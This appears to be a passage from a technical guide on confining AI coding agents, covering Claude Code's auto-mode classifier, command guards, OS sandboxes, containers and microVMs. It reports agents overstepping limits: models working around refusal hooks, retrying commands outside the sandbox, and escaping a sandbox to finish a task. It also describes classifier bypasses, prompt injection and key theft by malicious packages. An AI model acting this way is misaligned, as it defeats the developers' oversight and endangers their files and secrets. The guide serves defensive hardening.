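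The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast model call that gives a yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second call reasons through the same evidence before deciding. Both calls receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they could not sway the classifier towards approval, and the tool output because it may contain prompt injection. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks a person.

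The classifier's error rates given earlier come from the first two of Anthropic's three test sets:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

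The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic says auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, based on the 17% miss rate. That rate is the least certain number in the table, because nine misses among 52 actions are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily approved a force push.

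Auto mode did much worse on harder tests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for jobs such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions that followed. One reason was that 36.8% of all actions were file edits that never reached the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did review. Anthropic has since changed the classifier. For instance, it now receives the repository's state before a Git command that could discard uncommitted work.

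Auto mode also has trouble with effects that the command does not show. In Wu and colleagues' tests, 62.7% of tasks with harmful project tools still ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without approval. They used another company's model as the classifier, so the figure may differ for Anthropic's. But the design probably explains part of the result. The classifier receives the agent's tool calls but not the output, so it can judge a script that the agent writes but not the contents of one that came with the project.

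Auto mode looks much better when compared with human reviewers. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment and not on their own code. Still, the gap is so large that auto mode is very likely better than a tired person at catching commands that look dangerous, though the experiment did not test commands that look harmless.

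Anthropic also commissioned tests with deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found ways past the classifier, and after Anthropic improved it, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the same models with permission checks off, so the models themselves provided most of the resistance and the test could show little about the classifier. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about prompt injection, responded that he would like more independent confirmation.

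Willison objected in March that AI-based protections are non-deterministic, and said he would rather have a sandbox that restricts files and network connections deterministically. He is right to prefer the sandbox, but determinism is only part of the reason. dcg is largely deterministic too, and it allows a destructive `make clean` every time. A sandbox, by contrast, limits what any command can affect. Auto mode leaves some actions unchecked by design, and nobody can prove a language model correct in Anderson's sense. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

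### How far the "honest mistakes" defence holds

Emanuel and Gordon can reasonably reply that much of this criticism holds dcg to a standard it was not built for. They designed it to catch honest mistakes and say that a determined attacker can get past it. Anderson found the same limit in the commercial systems of 1972, whose controls were meant "to contain accidents or errors". Those controls were useful, but people got into trouble when they relied on them to stop attackers.

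A command guard works well when an agent tries to run `git reset --hard` without noticing uncommitted work. The danger is visible in the command, so the guard can prevent the loss with almost no effort.

But dcg also misses some honest mistakes. An agent can run a cleanup script without realising that it deletes the source directory, overwrite the wrong file with its editor, or call a remote service with the wrong project selected. dcg catches none of these, so its usefulness depends as much on how visible the mistake is in the command as on the agent's intentions.

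The defence is even weaker against an agent that keeps trying after a refusal. In auto mode, Anthropic tells Claude not to work around a block and limits the number of refusals. According to dcg's notes on Codex, the model can still get around the hook. So a developer who sees the same operation refused several times should stop the agent and find out what it is trying to do.

Emanuel and Gordon recommend frequent commits and pushes, and proper backups, in addition to the guard. These copies let the developer recover lost work whatever caused the loss, including a script or file edit that dcg never checked, as long as the agent cannot delete them too. They do not help with a leaked key, which the developer has to revoke and replace.

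## What does an operating-system sandbox add to a guard?

A command guard can't determine what `make clean` will delete. An operating-system sandbox lets `make` start, and the host's kernel blocks any deletion outside the directories that the sandbox leaves writable. The command still runs on the developer's machine with the usual compilers and package managers, so the developer doesn't need to build a container image. Claude Code, Codex and the agents in the code editors Cursor and Zed include such a sandbox.

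### Why vendors added sandboxes

The main reason was approval fatigue. Claude Code originally asked before every file write, shell command and network request, and Anthropic noticed within weeks that users were paying less attention. The 93% approval rate given earlier comes from Anthropic's usage data. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands an agent proposes are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them. The experiment in which hired testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands is stronger evidence of carelessness.

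The agent program can run commands that stay within the sandbox's limits without asking for permission. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Haugland's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (2026) reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

The two reductions are not comparable. Anthropic counted prompts within its own company, where work and settings may be unusual. Cursor counted stops, and Haugland doesn't say whether the sandboxed and unsandboxed agents were doing similar work. About a third of requests on supported platforms used the sandbox at the time, so the people who had it may have differed from those who didn't.

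None of the three figures measures how much harm a sandbox prevents. That would require comparing how often agents deleted or leaked something with and without a sandbox, and neither company reports such a comparison. With fewer prompts, people may read the remaining ones more carefully, but nobody reviews most of what the agent does inside the workspace.

### How the kernel enforces the limits

The kernel attaches the limits to a process. Child processes inherit these limits and cannot remove them.

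A sandbox doesn't limit the access of programs already running outside it. If a sandboxed command could send requests to Docker's background service, for example, that service would carry them out with far wider access than the command has. Sandboxes therefore also restrict the channels that programs on one machine use to communicate, such as Unix sockets.

On macOS, all four agents use Seatbelt, which is part of the operating system. The agent program writes a profile, a list of rules about files, network connections and system services, and starts the command under it with a tool called `sandbox-exec`. A rule that protects a project's Git hooks could look like this:

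```
(deny file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/shop/.git/hooks"))
```

Seatbelt dates from 2007. Apple deprecated it in 2016, but Haugland notes that Chrome and other important programs still depend on it. Cursor's developers chose Seatbelt after rejecting three alternatives. Apple's App Sandbox would have required them to sign every program an agent might run. Containers would have limited agents to Linux programs, and virtual machines took too long to start and used too much memory.

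Linux has no single equivalent, so agent programs combine several kernel features. Namespaces give a process its own version of part of the system, such as the filesystem or the network. A program called bubblewrap (`bwrap`) sets them up and then runs the command inside. Zed gives a minimal example, `bwrap --ro-bind / / -- echo hello`, which runs `echo` with the whole disk visible but read-only. An agent's sandbox adds the workspace as a writable directory. Deleting a file anywhere else then fails because the filesystem is read-only, one of the reasons listed earlier for refusing `unlink`.

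With Landlock, a process gives the kernel rules about which files it and its children may use, and the kernel refuses access to any others. Landlock doesn't change the process's view of the disk. Cursor uses Landlock to make files unreadable if the developer has told the agent to ignore them.

Seccomp filters system calls. It can block whole kinds of call, such as those that open network connections, but it can't easily filter calls by file, so it can supplement file restrictions but can't replace them.

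| Mechanism | System | What it restricts | Agents that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt | macOS | Files, network connections and system services | All four |
| Namespaces, through bubblewrap | Linux | Which files and networks the process can see, and which files it can change | Claude Code, Codex, Zed; Cursor as a fallback |
| Landlock | Linux | Which files the process can use | Cursor; Codex as a fallback |
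| Seccomp | Linux | Which system calls the process can make | Codex, Cursor; Claude Code as an option |

These choices change quickly. Codex on Linux relied on Landlock to control file access when Willison (2025) described it in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*. OpenAI's *Permissions* now lists bubblewrap as the main mechanism.

Seatbelt checks each write as it happens, so a rule can cover files that don't exist yet. Bubblewrap sets up the filesystem before the command starts, so to protect a missing file on Linux, Claude Code puts an empty read-only file in its place while the command runs. Zed's *Sandboxing* warns that its Linux sandbox may not protect Git files that a command creates in a directory that had none.

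### What Claude Code's sandbox allows

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. A developer can turn it on with the `/sandbox` command or in a settings file. If the sandbox can't start, for instance because bubblewrap isn't installed, Claude Code runs commands without it. The setting `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit instead.

Once the sandbox is on, commands can write to the workspace, a temporary directory, and any directories the developer has added to the session. They can read almost the whole disk, including SSH keys and cloud credentials, because Anthropic provides no built-in list of secrets to hide. By default, the main protection for these secrets is the limit on where commands can send them.

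Some files are read-only even inside the workspace, including Claude Code's own settings, the list of MCP servers, shell startup files, and Git's hooks and configuration. If a command could edit these files, it could add a hook that Claude Code would later run outside the sandbox. Granting write access to the surrounding directory doesn't lift this protection; only switching off the file restrictions altogether does.

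This partly solves the tampering problem described earlier, because a sandboxed command can't remove dcg from Claude Code's settings. But the protected list doesn't include dcg's own configuration files in the project, so a developer who uses dcg with the sandbox should add those files to the `denyWrite` setting.

The sandbox has two approval modes. In auto-allow mode, most sandboxed commands run without a prompt. In the other mode, Claude Code prompts for approval as usual and the sandbox is an extra layer. Deny rules and specific ask rules, such as one for `git push`, still apply in auto-allow mode. So do the normal permission checks for an `rm` command that Claude Code recognises as targeting a critical directory.

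### How commands reach the network

A sandboxed command has no direct network connection. On Linux, it runs in a network namespace that isn't connected to anything. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks every connection except to a proxy, a program that forwards other programs' traffic. Claude Code runs this proxy outside the sandbox and sets environment variables that point programs to it.

The proxy checks each requested hostname against a list of allowed hosts, which starts empty. When a command requests an unlisted host, it waits while Claude Code prompts the developer, who can allow the host for the session or permanently. With `strictAllowlist` on, the proxy blocks unlisted hosts without prompting.

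Programs such as npm and `curl` read the proxy variables and work once the developer has allowed the host. Most database drivers ignore the variables, so they can't connect even to an allowed host. This is inconvenient, but it means a program can't bypass the host list just by ignoring the proxy.

The proxy normally doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't distinguish a download from an upload to the same host. It also relies on the host name the program supplies. Anthropic acknowledges that malicious code may be able to exploit this to reach a host that isn't on the list.

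### A package installation, step by step

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to add a library to a web project. The sandbox is on in auto-allow mode with the default lists of directories and hosts, and Claude Code otherwise asks for approval as usual. The model proposes `npm install` with the library's name. npm downloads the package from a registry, a public server that stores packages, and may run the package's install script.

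| What the installation tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the project's list of dependencies | Succeeds |
| Contact the npm registry | Asks the first time |
| Write packages to `node_modules` in the workspace | Succeeds |
| Write to npm's cache in the home directory | Fails |
| Fetch a dependency from a Git server over SSH | Fails on macOS; works on Linux once the host is allowed |
| Install script changes a source file in the workspace | Succeeds |
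| Install script reads a cloud key | Succeeds |
| Install script edits a shell startup file in the home directory | Fails |
| Install script contacts an unfamiliar server | Asks |

The command runs without a prompt until npm contacts the registry. In auto mode, Claude submits the command with a list of the hosts the command needs, and the classifier reviews both together. If the classifier approves, the command can connect to those hosts, but the approval applies to that command only.

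The cache failure may stop the installation, even though the cache is harmless. The developer can add the cache directory to the `allowWrite` setting, but a separate cache in the temporary directory would be safer because programs outside the sandbox wouldn't use the same files. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* describes a setting that moves the caches of npm and other build tools to a temporary directory, although sandboxed and unsandboxed commands then share those caches.

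If the package is malicious, its install script can read the cloud key. If the script then tries to send the key to a host that isn't already allowed, the sandbox prompts the developer, who may notice that the host is unfamiliar. A guard that checks only the command `npm install` would not show this prompt. The prompt helps only if the developer reads it, and the script can avoid it by sending the key to an allowed host.

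The protection covers only the installation. If the developer later starts the project from an ordinary terminal, the package's code runs with the developer's full access. The same is true of code the agent writes. For example, a sandboxed agent can change a build file that an editor or the developer may later run outside the sandbox. Zed recommends reviewing the changes before committing them. It makes sense to also review build files and dependencies before running the project.

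### What stays outside the sandbox

The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns that the most common mistake is assuming the built-in sandbox restricts everything. Like the hooks and local MCP servers mentioned earlier, Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages are outside the sandbox. These tools follow permission rules instead.

A developer who wants to hide a key therefore has to stop both shell commands and the file tool from reading it. The sandbox setting `denyRead` stops only shell commands. A permission rule that denies `Read` for the key's path stops both, because Claude Code also adds such rules to the sandbox's restrictions.

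Some shell commands also run outside the sandbox. Docker's commands don't work there, so developers can list them under `excludedCommands`, which lets them run with no file or network limits. Claude Code matches these entries against the command's text, which brings back some of the weaknesses of a command guard. An excluded tool may act on a workspace file that the agent can edit, as `docker compose` does. A narrow pattern is safer than one that covers every Docker command.

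Commands more often leave the sandbox through a retry. When a sandboxed command fails, Claude may propose running it again without the sandbox. By default, Claude Code requires approval for the retry from a person in manual mode or from the classifier in auto mode. In `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips prompts, the retry runs without approval.

If npm fails because it can't write to its cache, Claude may propose repeating the whole installation outside the sandbox. If the developer approves this to fix the cache error, the package's install script also gets full access. Allowing writes to the cache directory instead fixes the error and keeps the script confined.

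Existing permission rules can approve the retry without anyone noticing. For example, a rule that allows all `npm` commands, perhaps written before the developer turned on the sandbox, also lets them run again outside it. Such rules are common, so old ones are worth checking before a developer relies on the sandbox.

Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` disables the retry, although excluded commands still run outside. A stricter configuration for the web project could look like this:

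```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "network": { "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org"] }
  },
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(~/.ssh/**)", "Read(~/.aws/**)"]
  }
}
```

These settings hide the developer's SSH keys and Amazon credentials, so commands that need them will fail. A repository can come with its own settings that loosen the sandbox, for instance by excluding more commands from it. Putting this configuration in the developer's own settings file keeps the retry off but doesn't stop a repository from adding exclusions. Claude Code ignores a repository's exclusions if the developer passes the configuration with the `--settings` flag or an administrator puts it in managed settings.

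Developers who skip permission prompts also need to turn on `strictAllowlist`. Without it, sandboxed commands in `bypassPermissions` mode can reach any host the developer hasn't explicitly denied. Turning on the sandbox alone limits where commands can write, but puts almost no limit on where they can send data.

### Putting the whole agent inside

Anthropic says the built-in sandbox isn't enough for fully unattended work, because it covers only shell commands. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, `srt`, applies the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap limits to the entire agent program. Starting the agent with `srt claude` puts its file tools, hooks and local MCP servers inside the sandbox too.

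The runtime starts with no network access and almost no writable directories. The developer has to allow writes to the project and to Claude Code's own configuration directory, and connections to the servers that run the model. If the settings file is invalid, the runtime does not start. If the default file is missing, it starts with its strict built-in limits.

A sandbox that encloses Claude Code has to let it write to its configuration directory while it works, but Claude Code also loads hooks and permission rules from there. A compromised session could leave a hook that runs without restrictions the next time the developer starts Claude Code outside the sandbox. Anthropic advises denying writes to each file that holds hooks or permission rules. The runtime is still a beta preview, so its settings may change.

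### Hiding a secret from the command that uses it

Some commands need a secret, such as the token npm may need to download a company's private packages. With credential masking, Claude Code gives the command a placeholder instead of the token. When the command sends the placeholder to a host approved for that token, the proxy replaces it with the real value.

A malicious install script could then steal only the placeholder. But it could still use the token's permissions on the approved host, perhaps to publish a package, so the token should allow as little as possible.

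Masking requires an experimental setting that makes the proxy decrypt traffic. It works for environment variables on macOS and Linux, but for credential files only on Linux. On macOS, Claude Code blocks the credential file instead. Developers who mask part of a file should check the result, because by default commands on Linux can read the real file if the masking pattern matches nothing.

### How the defaults differ in Codex, Cursor and Zed

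The defaults described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Cursor's *Run Modes* and Zed's documentation resemble Claude Code's but differ in several important ways. The entries for Codex date from mid-2026, those for Zed from August, and the others from October and November.

| Default | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Cursor | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on | No | Yes | Yes, in the recommended mode | Yes |
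| Writable | Workspace and temporary directory | Workspace and temporary directories | Workspace and temporary directories | Workspace and temporary directory |
| Readable | Most of the disk | Most of the disk | Most of the disk | Most of the disk |
| Network | Asks for each new host | Off; asks before a command uses it | Common developer hosts allowed | Off; asks for access |
| Read-only in `.git` | Hooks and configuration | Everything | Hooks and some configuration | Everything |
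| Who approves running outside | Person or classifier | Person | Classifier | Person |

Cursor has the most permissive network default. Its built-in list of allowed hosts includes the main package registries, so its sandbox permits the connection that Claude Code asked about in the example above. The list also includes broad services such as `github.com`, where anyone can create an account and receive data. According to a reply in a May 2026 forum thread, *Auto-Run network access sandbox.json + Defaults seems to not be working*, the list filters traffic but doesn't decide whether Cursor asks for approval, so a command that connects only to allowed hosts can still trigger a prompt. Cursor has since introduced its current default mode, in which a classifier reviews commands that can't run in the sandbox.

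How a sandbox treats `.git` affects how much work an agent can destroy. In Codex and Zed, sandboxed commands can't change anything in `.git`, so the committed history survives even if a command deletes the rest of the workspace. `git reset --hard` should fail too, because it has to update files in `.git`. The agent can't commit inside the sandbox either. Claude Code and Cursor leave most of `.git` writable, which makes commits convenient but leaves the local history exposed, so a command guard and regular pushes to a remote server are more useful there. In all four, a plain `rm` can still delete uncommitted files from the workspace, although Cursor has a separate setting that requires approval for deletions.

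The agents also respond differently when the sandbox can't start. Zed may run the command anyway and show a warning, much as Claude Code does by default. With its newer permission profiles, which are in beta, Codex by default refuses to run a command if it can't enforce the chosen limits.

All three have coverage gaps similar to Claude Code's. Codex uses separate controls for MCP servers, and Zed's sandbox covers only the terminal and web-fetching tools of Zed's own agent. A developer who runs Claude Code inside Zed therefore has to turn on Claude Code's own sandbox.

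dcg is meant only to catch honest mistakes, whereas Zed says it designed its sandbox to withstand a determined attacker. That is a reasonable aim for a boundary the kernel enforces, but Zed warns that bugs in the operating system or its own code could let a command through. The permissive reading rules are a more immediate weakness, since they let a sandboxed command read a key without exploiting any bug. In October 2026, Cursor added a stricter mode that limits sandboxed commands to the workspace, approved paths and the system files that common tools need. Codex's permission profiles can impose similar limits. Developers who keep the default rules have to list each secret they want to hide, and any they forget remain readable.

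## What does a container protect, and what does it leave exposed?

An operating-system sandbox usually starts with the developer's whole disk and removes access, whereas a container gives the agent only the files in its image (a packaged set of system files and tools) and whatever the developer mounts. A secret the developer forgets about therefore stays outside the container.

### How Docker builds a container

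Docker, the best-known program for running containers, starts them through a background service called the daemon. The daemon has the kernel create a set of namespaces, the feature that bubblewrap also uses. The agent then has its own filesystem, network interfaces and process list. If it lists the running programs, it finds its own shell and builds but not the developer's browser or password manager.

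Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic the container can use. Docker says they do not help keep one container away from another's data. They are still useful when an agent starts a test that would otherwise take all the laptop's memory.

Docker also limits what root, the administrator account, can do inside a container. Linux divides root's powers into capabilities, and Docker drops all but a short list of them, so root in a container can't, for example, load code into the kernel. Finally, Docker's default seccomp filter blocks some system calls, around 44 out of more than 300 by Docker's count. Docker calls the filter "moderately protective", because a stricter one would break more programs.

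Docker's `--privileged` flag removes most of a container's protection. Developers sometimes turn it on to run a second sandbox inside the container, but shayon.dev argues that this setup is probably weaker than an ordinary container with no second sandbox.

### The whole agent inside

A container encloses the agent's file tools, hooks and local MCP servers, which Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not. It also prevents the agent from rerunning a failed command on the host, a retry that weakens the built-in sandbox.

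If an agent in a container mistakenly runs `rm -rf ~`, it deletes the container's home directory, not the developer's. The developer may have to sign in to Claude Code again and rebuild the container, but loses no work.

Unlike the rest of the container, the workspace usually holds the same files as the host, so if the agent deletes a source directory there, the directory disappears from the host at once. A `.env` file containing passwords comes into the container with the rest of the project. Anthropic points out that isolation doesn't change what the agent program sends to the model, so any file Claude reads still leaves the machine.

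A plain container protects Git's hooks less than the built-in sandbox does. The sandbox keeps them read-only, but an agent in a container can change them if they are in a writable mount, and a changed hook would run on the host the next time the developer commits from an ordinary terminal. Developers can also run the built-in sandbox inside the container, but an unprivileged container needs a setting that weakens the sandbox.

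Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, describes a stricter arrangement for one developer's laptop. The host's repository is read-only inside the sandbox, and the agent works on a clone. At the end of the day, the developer fetches the agent's commits and decides which branches to merge. The agent can ruin its clone but not the original. However, the agent can't see uncommitted changes in the original, and the developer can't watch the agent's edits appear in the editor.

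### Anthropic's example dev container

A dev container is a container that a code editor manages from a settings file in the project. The editor's window stays on the host, while the terminal, build tools and agent run inside. Anthropic publishes an example for Claude Code, with a settings file named *Claude Code Sandbox*, a recipe for the image and a firewall script. In copies from spring 2026, they set up the following:

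| Item | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| Project directory | Writable, shared with the host |
| Claude Code's login, settings and session history | Writable, in storage that Docker manages |
| Shell history | Writable, in storage that Docker manages |
| Host's home directory, SSH keys and cloud credentials | Nothing |
| Docker's control socket | Nothing |
| User account | `node`, which isn't root but may run the firewall script as root |
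| Hosts on the firewall's list | GitHub, the npm registry, Anthropic's API, two services for error reports and feature settings, and the servers for VS Code extensions and updates |
| Other destinations | DNS and SSH servers at any address, and the local Docker network |

The firewall script runs each time the container starts. It looks up the network addresses of the listed hosts, downloads the address ranges that GitHub publishes, allows connections to all of these and rejects the rest. It then checks that a connection to example.com fails and one to GitHub succeeds. Claude Code's own sandbox prompts the developer about an unlisted host, but this firewall blocks it without a prompt, which suits unattended work.

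If the script can't download GitHub's address ranges when the container starts, it stops with an error before it has blocked anything. A developer who plans to leave the agent unattended should first check that the script finished without an error.

Even when it works, the firewall is looser than "default-deny" suggests. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Development containers* says the firewall allows DNS and SSH connections. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* adds that the SSH rule covers any address, not just GitHub's. Formal, which sells access controls for such connections, also notes that the firewall checks addresses, not host names. Several sites can share an address, so allowing one may allow others. Developers can tighten the firewall a little by deleting the SSH rule. Git over SSH to GitHub should still work, because the firewall separately allows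 every kind of connection to GitHub's addresses.

On Linux, the local Docker network includes the host and any other containers attached to it, so the agent may be able to reach a development database that accepts connections from that network.

The malicious package from the previous section has an install script that looks for a cloud key. In this container the script finds none, but it can read the project and Claude Code's login. It could then send them out through one of the allowed services, since some accept uploads from anyone with an account. Anthropic warns that when Claude runs without permission prompts, the container doesn't stop a malicious project from stealing anything inside it, including that login, and tells developers to use the container only with repositories they trust.

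The agent can also edit the container's settings, since they are in the project directory. An edit could add a mount or remove the firewall at the next rebuild. The settings file can also name a command for the editor to run on the host, possibly the next time the container starts, without a rebuild. The security company Trail of Bits mounts the settings directory read-only in its dev container for Claude Code, *claude code devcontainer*. Anyone who uses Anthropic's version should do the same or review changes to that directory before starting or rebuilding the container.

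### Changing one setting at a time

Most of the protection comes from what the configuration leaves out, and one added line can remove it.

**Mounting the home directory.** A developer might mount their home directory in the container so that the agent can use their Git settings. The agent can then read their SSH keys and other projects, and `rm -rf` on the wrong directory deletes real work, as it would without a container. The agent can also edit the shell startup files, which run on the host when the developer next opens a terminal. A read-only mount stops the agent from changing or deleting files, but not from reading and leaking them. Trail of Bits mounts only the Git settings file, read-only, and suggests a shared "drop folder" for passing in anything else.

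**Passing in a cloud token.** A cloud token leaves the container's files as isolated as before, but it gives the agent access to cloud resources outside the container. If the token's permissions include deleting a production database, the agent can do that from inside the container, provided the firewall allows the cloud provider's address. The developer would have to allow that address for the token to be useful. Install scripts and tests in the container can normally read the token too, and anyone who obtains a copy can use it from elsewhere. Anthropic recommends tokens that are short-lived or work for only one repository. Formal suggests keeping the real key in a proxy outside the container, much like the credential masking described earlier.

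**Exposing the Docker socket.** Programs control the Docker daemon by sending requests through the Docker socket. Developers expose it so that an agent can build images or start a test database. The daemon normally runs as root and will mount any host directory into a new container, so Docker says only trusted users should control it. On Linux, an agent with the socket effectively has root access to the host, which can be more access than it would have had without a container. On a Mac, Docker runs its containers in a Linux virtual machine, so the agent would control that machine and any Mac directories Docker shares with it. This exposes more than any other change on this list. It is safer to run an agent that needs Docker in a virtual machine with its own Docker daemon.

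If the network is left open, the container still protects the host's files, but nothing limits where the agent or a package can send what it reads. Trail of Bits leaves the network open by default and has Claude run commands without confirmation. It advises restricting the network when the code may have malicious dependencies. That default is reasonable for public code if the container holds no secrets other than the Claude login, which could still be stolen. For a company's private source code, the firewall is worth the occasional blocked download.

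### The shared kernel

In the cases so far, the container has worked as intended, but it can also fail because its processes make system calls to the same kernel as everything else on the machine. If a kernel flaw lets a process take control of the kernel, the namespaces no longer confine it. A flaw in the container runtime, the program that sets containers up, can have a similar effect. Researchers have found ways out of containers through both kinds of flaw.

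The seccomp filter helps only if the flaw is in a system call it blocks. In April 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw in Linux kernels going back to about 2017. Docker (2026) reports that containers with default settings were exposed and that the effects could reach the host and other containers. Attack code was public before many Linux distributions had a fix. Docker tightened its filter, but the first attempt broke networking for many 32-bit programs, and the second also depended on security modules that not every host has turned on. Docker advised users to update the kernel.

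A firewall inside the container makes the kernel problem slightly worse. Anthropic's example adds two network capabilities for its firewall script. In 2026 an AI system from the security company XBOW found a kernel flaw that gives root access to a process with one of these, `NET_ADMIN`. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that malware in a container with this capability could in theory have taken over the host. Linux developers patched the flaw in July. The `node` user doesn't normally hold the capability, so malware would first have to become root inside the container. Anthropic says developers can leave out the script and the capabilities and use their own network controls. Winninger does this by filtering traffic on the host, where the agent can't change the rules.

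Rootless containers limit the damage an escape can do. With Docker's *Rootless mode*, the daemon and the containers run under an ordinary user account, and root inside the container has no special powers outside it. Someone who escapes through a flaw in the daemon or the runtime gets at most that account's access. This helps a lot on a shared server but may matter less on a laptop, where the account is often the developer's own and owns the projects and keys that need protecting. Rootless mode also doesn't protect against a kernel flaw that lets any user become root.

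Winninger avoids the first problem by giving the agent a separate account on the host. His containers use Podman, an alternative to Docker, in rootless mode. They have a read-only system image, no Linux capabilities, a limit of 200 processes and a fixed share of memory and processor time. He still considers them a weaker boundary than a virtual machine and uses them only when the agent needs the graphics card.

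gVisor deals with the kernel more directly by putting a second one in between. Its main part, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that does much of a kernel's work. When code in the container makes a system call, the Sentry intercepts it and handles it itself. According to shayon.dev, the Sentry implements around 200 Linux calls but needs only about 70 of the host's, and a separate process opens files on its behalf. An attacker would therefore have to find a flaw in the Sentry and then another way out through that smaller set of calls. A bug in the host's version of a call that the Sentry handles itself is out of reach.

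gVisor's extra step slows every system call, most noticeably in programs that read and write many files, such as builds and package installations. Winninger decided against gVisor because its support for graphics cards is experimental. gVisor has also had security flaws of its own. It doesn't change the container's mounts, so an agent can still delete the whole workspace.

### Is a container a security boundary?

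Security engineers disagree about how far to trust the shared kernel. In September 2026, the security company Depthfirst said that "Containers are no longer a security boundary" and advised moving untrusted programs to microVMs, small virtual machines with their own kernels. It counted 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of the year. Many kernel bugs don't help an attacker escape a container, so the count alone is weak evidence.

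Depthfirst argues more convincingly that AI models can now write a working attack as soon as someone discloses a bug, while Linux distributions take weeks to ship the fix. One example is a flaw that Depthfirst itself discovered. The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) reports that kernel developers fixed the flaw on 6 August, but that Ubuntu still hadn't shipped the fix when Depthfirst published attack code on 22 September. During those weeks, a developer on Ubuntu could install every available update and still have a container that an attacker could escape.

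Docker, however, describes its containers as "by default, quite secure", especially if the processes inside don't run as root. An engineer at Red Hat (2026) tested such a claim against Copy Fail on OpenShift, the company's platform for running containers on servers. He became root inside the container almost immediately, but Red Hat reported in a second article that he couldn't reach the host.

This result shows that extra layers can stop an attack even when the kernel has a serious flaw. But it was one engineer's attempt on his employer's product, and someone else might have succeeded. OpenShift also has defences that a developer's laptop may lack. The engineer wrote that his readers' default controls probably weren't protecting them from the flaw, and he counted four major Linux flaws of this type in about two weeks.

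Both sides are mostly concerned with servers that run strangers' programs next to each other. For a single developer's agent, the answer depends on where the harm comes from.

A container with few mounts prevents nearly all the harm an agent could do outside the workspace by mistake, such as deleting the wrong directory or printing a key it came across. A stronger boundary would add little protection against these mistakes, because they don't involve attacking the kernel.

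A container's protection is less certain against an agent that works around restrictions to finish its task. The agent will probably try the easy routes first, such as a token in an environment variable or an exposed Docker socket, and the developer can close those. But Anthropic's models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and a model that can write kernel attacks might use one. A well-configured container on an updated kernel still seems adequate for supervised work, though this is less certain than it was a year ago.

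Depthfirst's advice is meant for code from an attacker, and it is sound for that case. A developer who asks an agent to build and test an unfamiliar repository should use gVisor or a virtual machine. But most attackers probably won't need to escape the container, because Claude Code's login, the private source code and any tokens are already inside it. A stronger boundary therefore adds little protection until the developer has removed the secrets and restricted the network.

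## What does a virtual machine add, and what can still go wrong?

An attacker who exploits a kernel flaw inside a virtual machine still has to get past the software that runs the machine. The protection a virtual machine adds to a container's depends on how well that software resists attack and on what the developer allows through it.

### A second kernel

The processor runs most of a virtual machine's instructions directly. The hypervisor gives the virtual machine its own region of memory and takes over when the code inside tries to do something that could affect the rest of the computer. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, supplies virtual devices such as a disk and a network card.

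Suppose an agent in a virtual machine deletes a file with `rm`. The `unlink` call goes to the guest kernel, which runs inside the virtual machine. If the file is on the virtual disk, the guest kernel removes it there and the developer's own files are unaffected. If the file is in a workspace mounted from the host, the guest kernel passes the request to the host, which deletes the real file even though the isolation is working as designed.

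A hostile program inside the virtual machine can try to attack the monitor by sending malformed input to a virtual device. A full virtual machine imitates a general-purpose computer and needs many of these devices. A microVM has only a few, so it starts faster and has less code to attack, but that code can still contain errors. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) lists a serious memory error in a virtual device of each of two microVM monitors, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor. Either error could have helped an attacker reach the host, though nobody had published a complete attack when the developers fixed them in spring 2026.

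### A private Docker engine

Docker Sandboxes runs each coding agent in its own microVM on the developer's computer. For example, `sbx run claude` starts a microVM with Claude Code inside. Firecracker works only on Linux, so Docker wrote a new virtual machine monitor that uses the hypervisors built into macOS, Windows and Linux (Docker, *Why MicroVMs*, 2026).

The agent can use `sudo` to act as root inside the microVM, so it can install system packages as a developer would. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the product relies on the hypervisor rather than user accounts to confine the agent.

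Each microVM also has its own Docker engine, so the developer doesn't have to expose the host's Docker socket. The agent can build images and start a test database with `docker compose up`. If it deletes every container it can find, the developer's containers are unaffected because they run on the host's engine.

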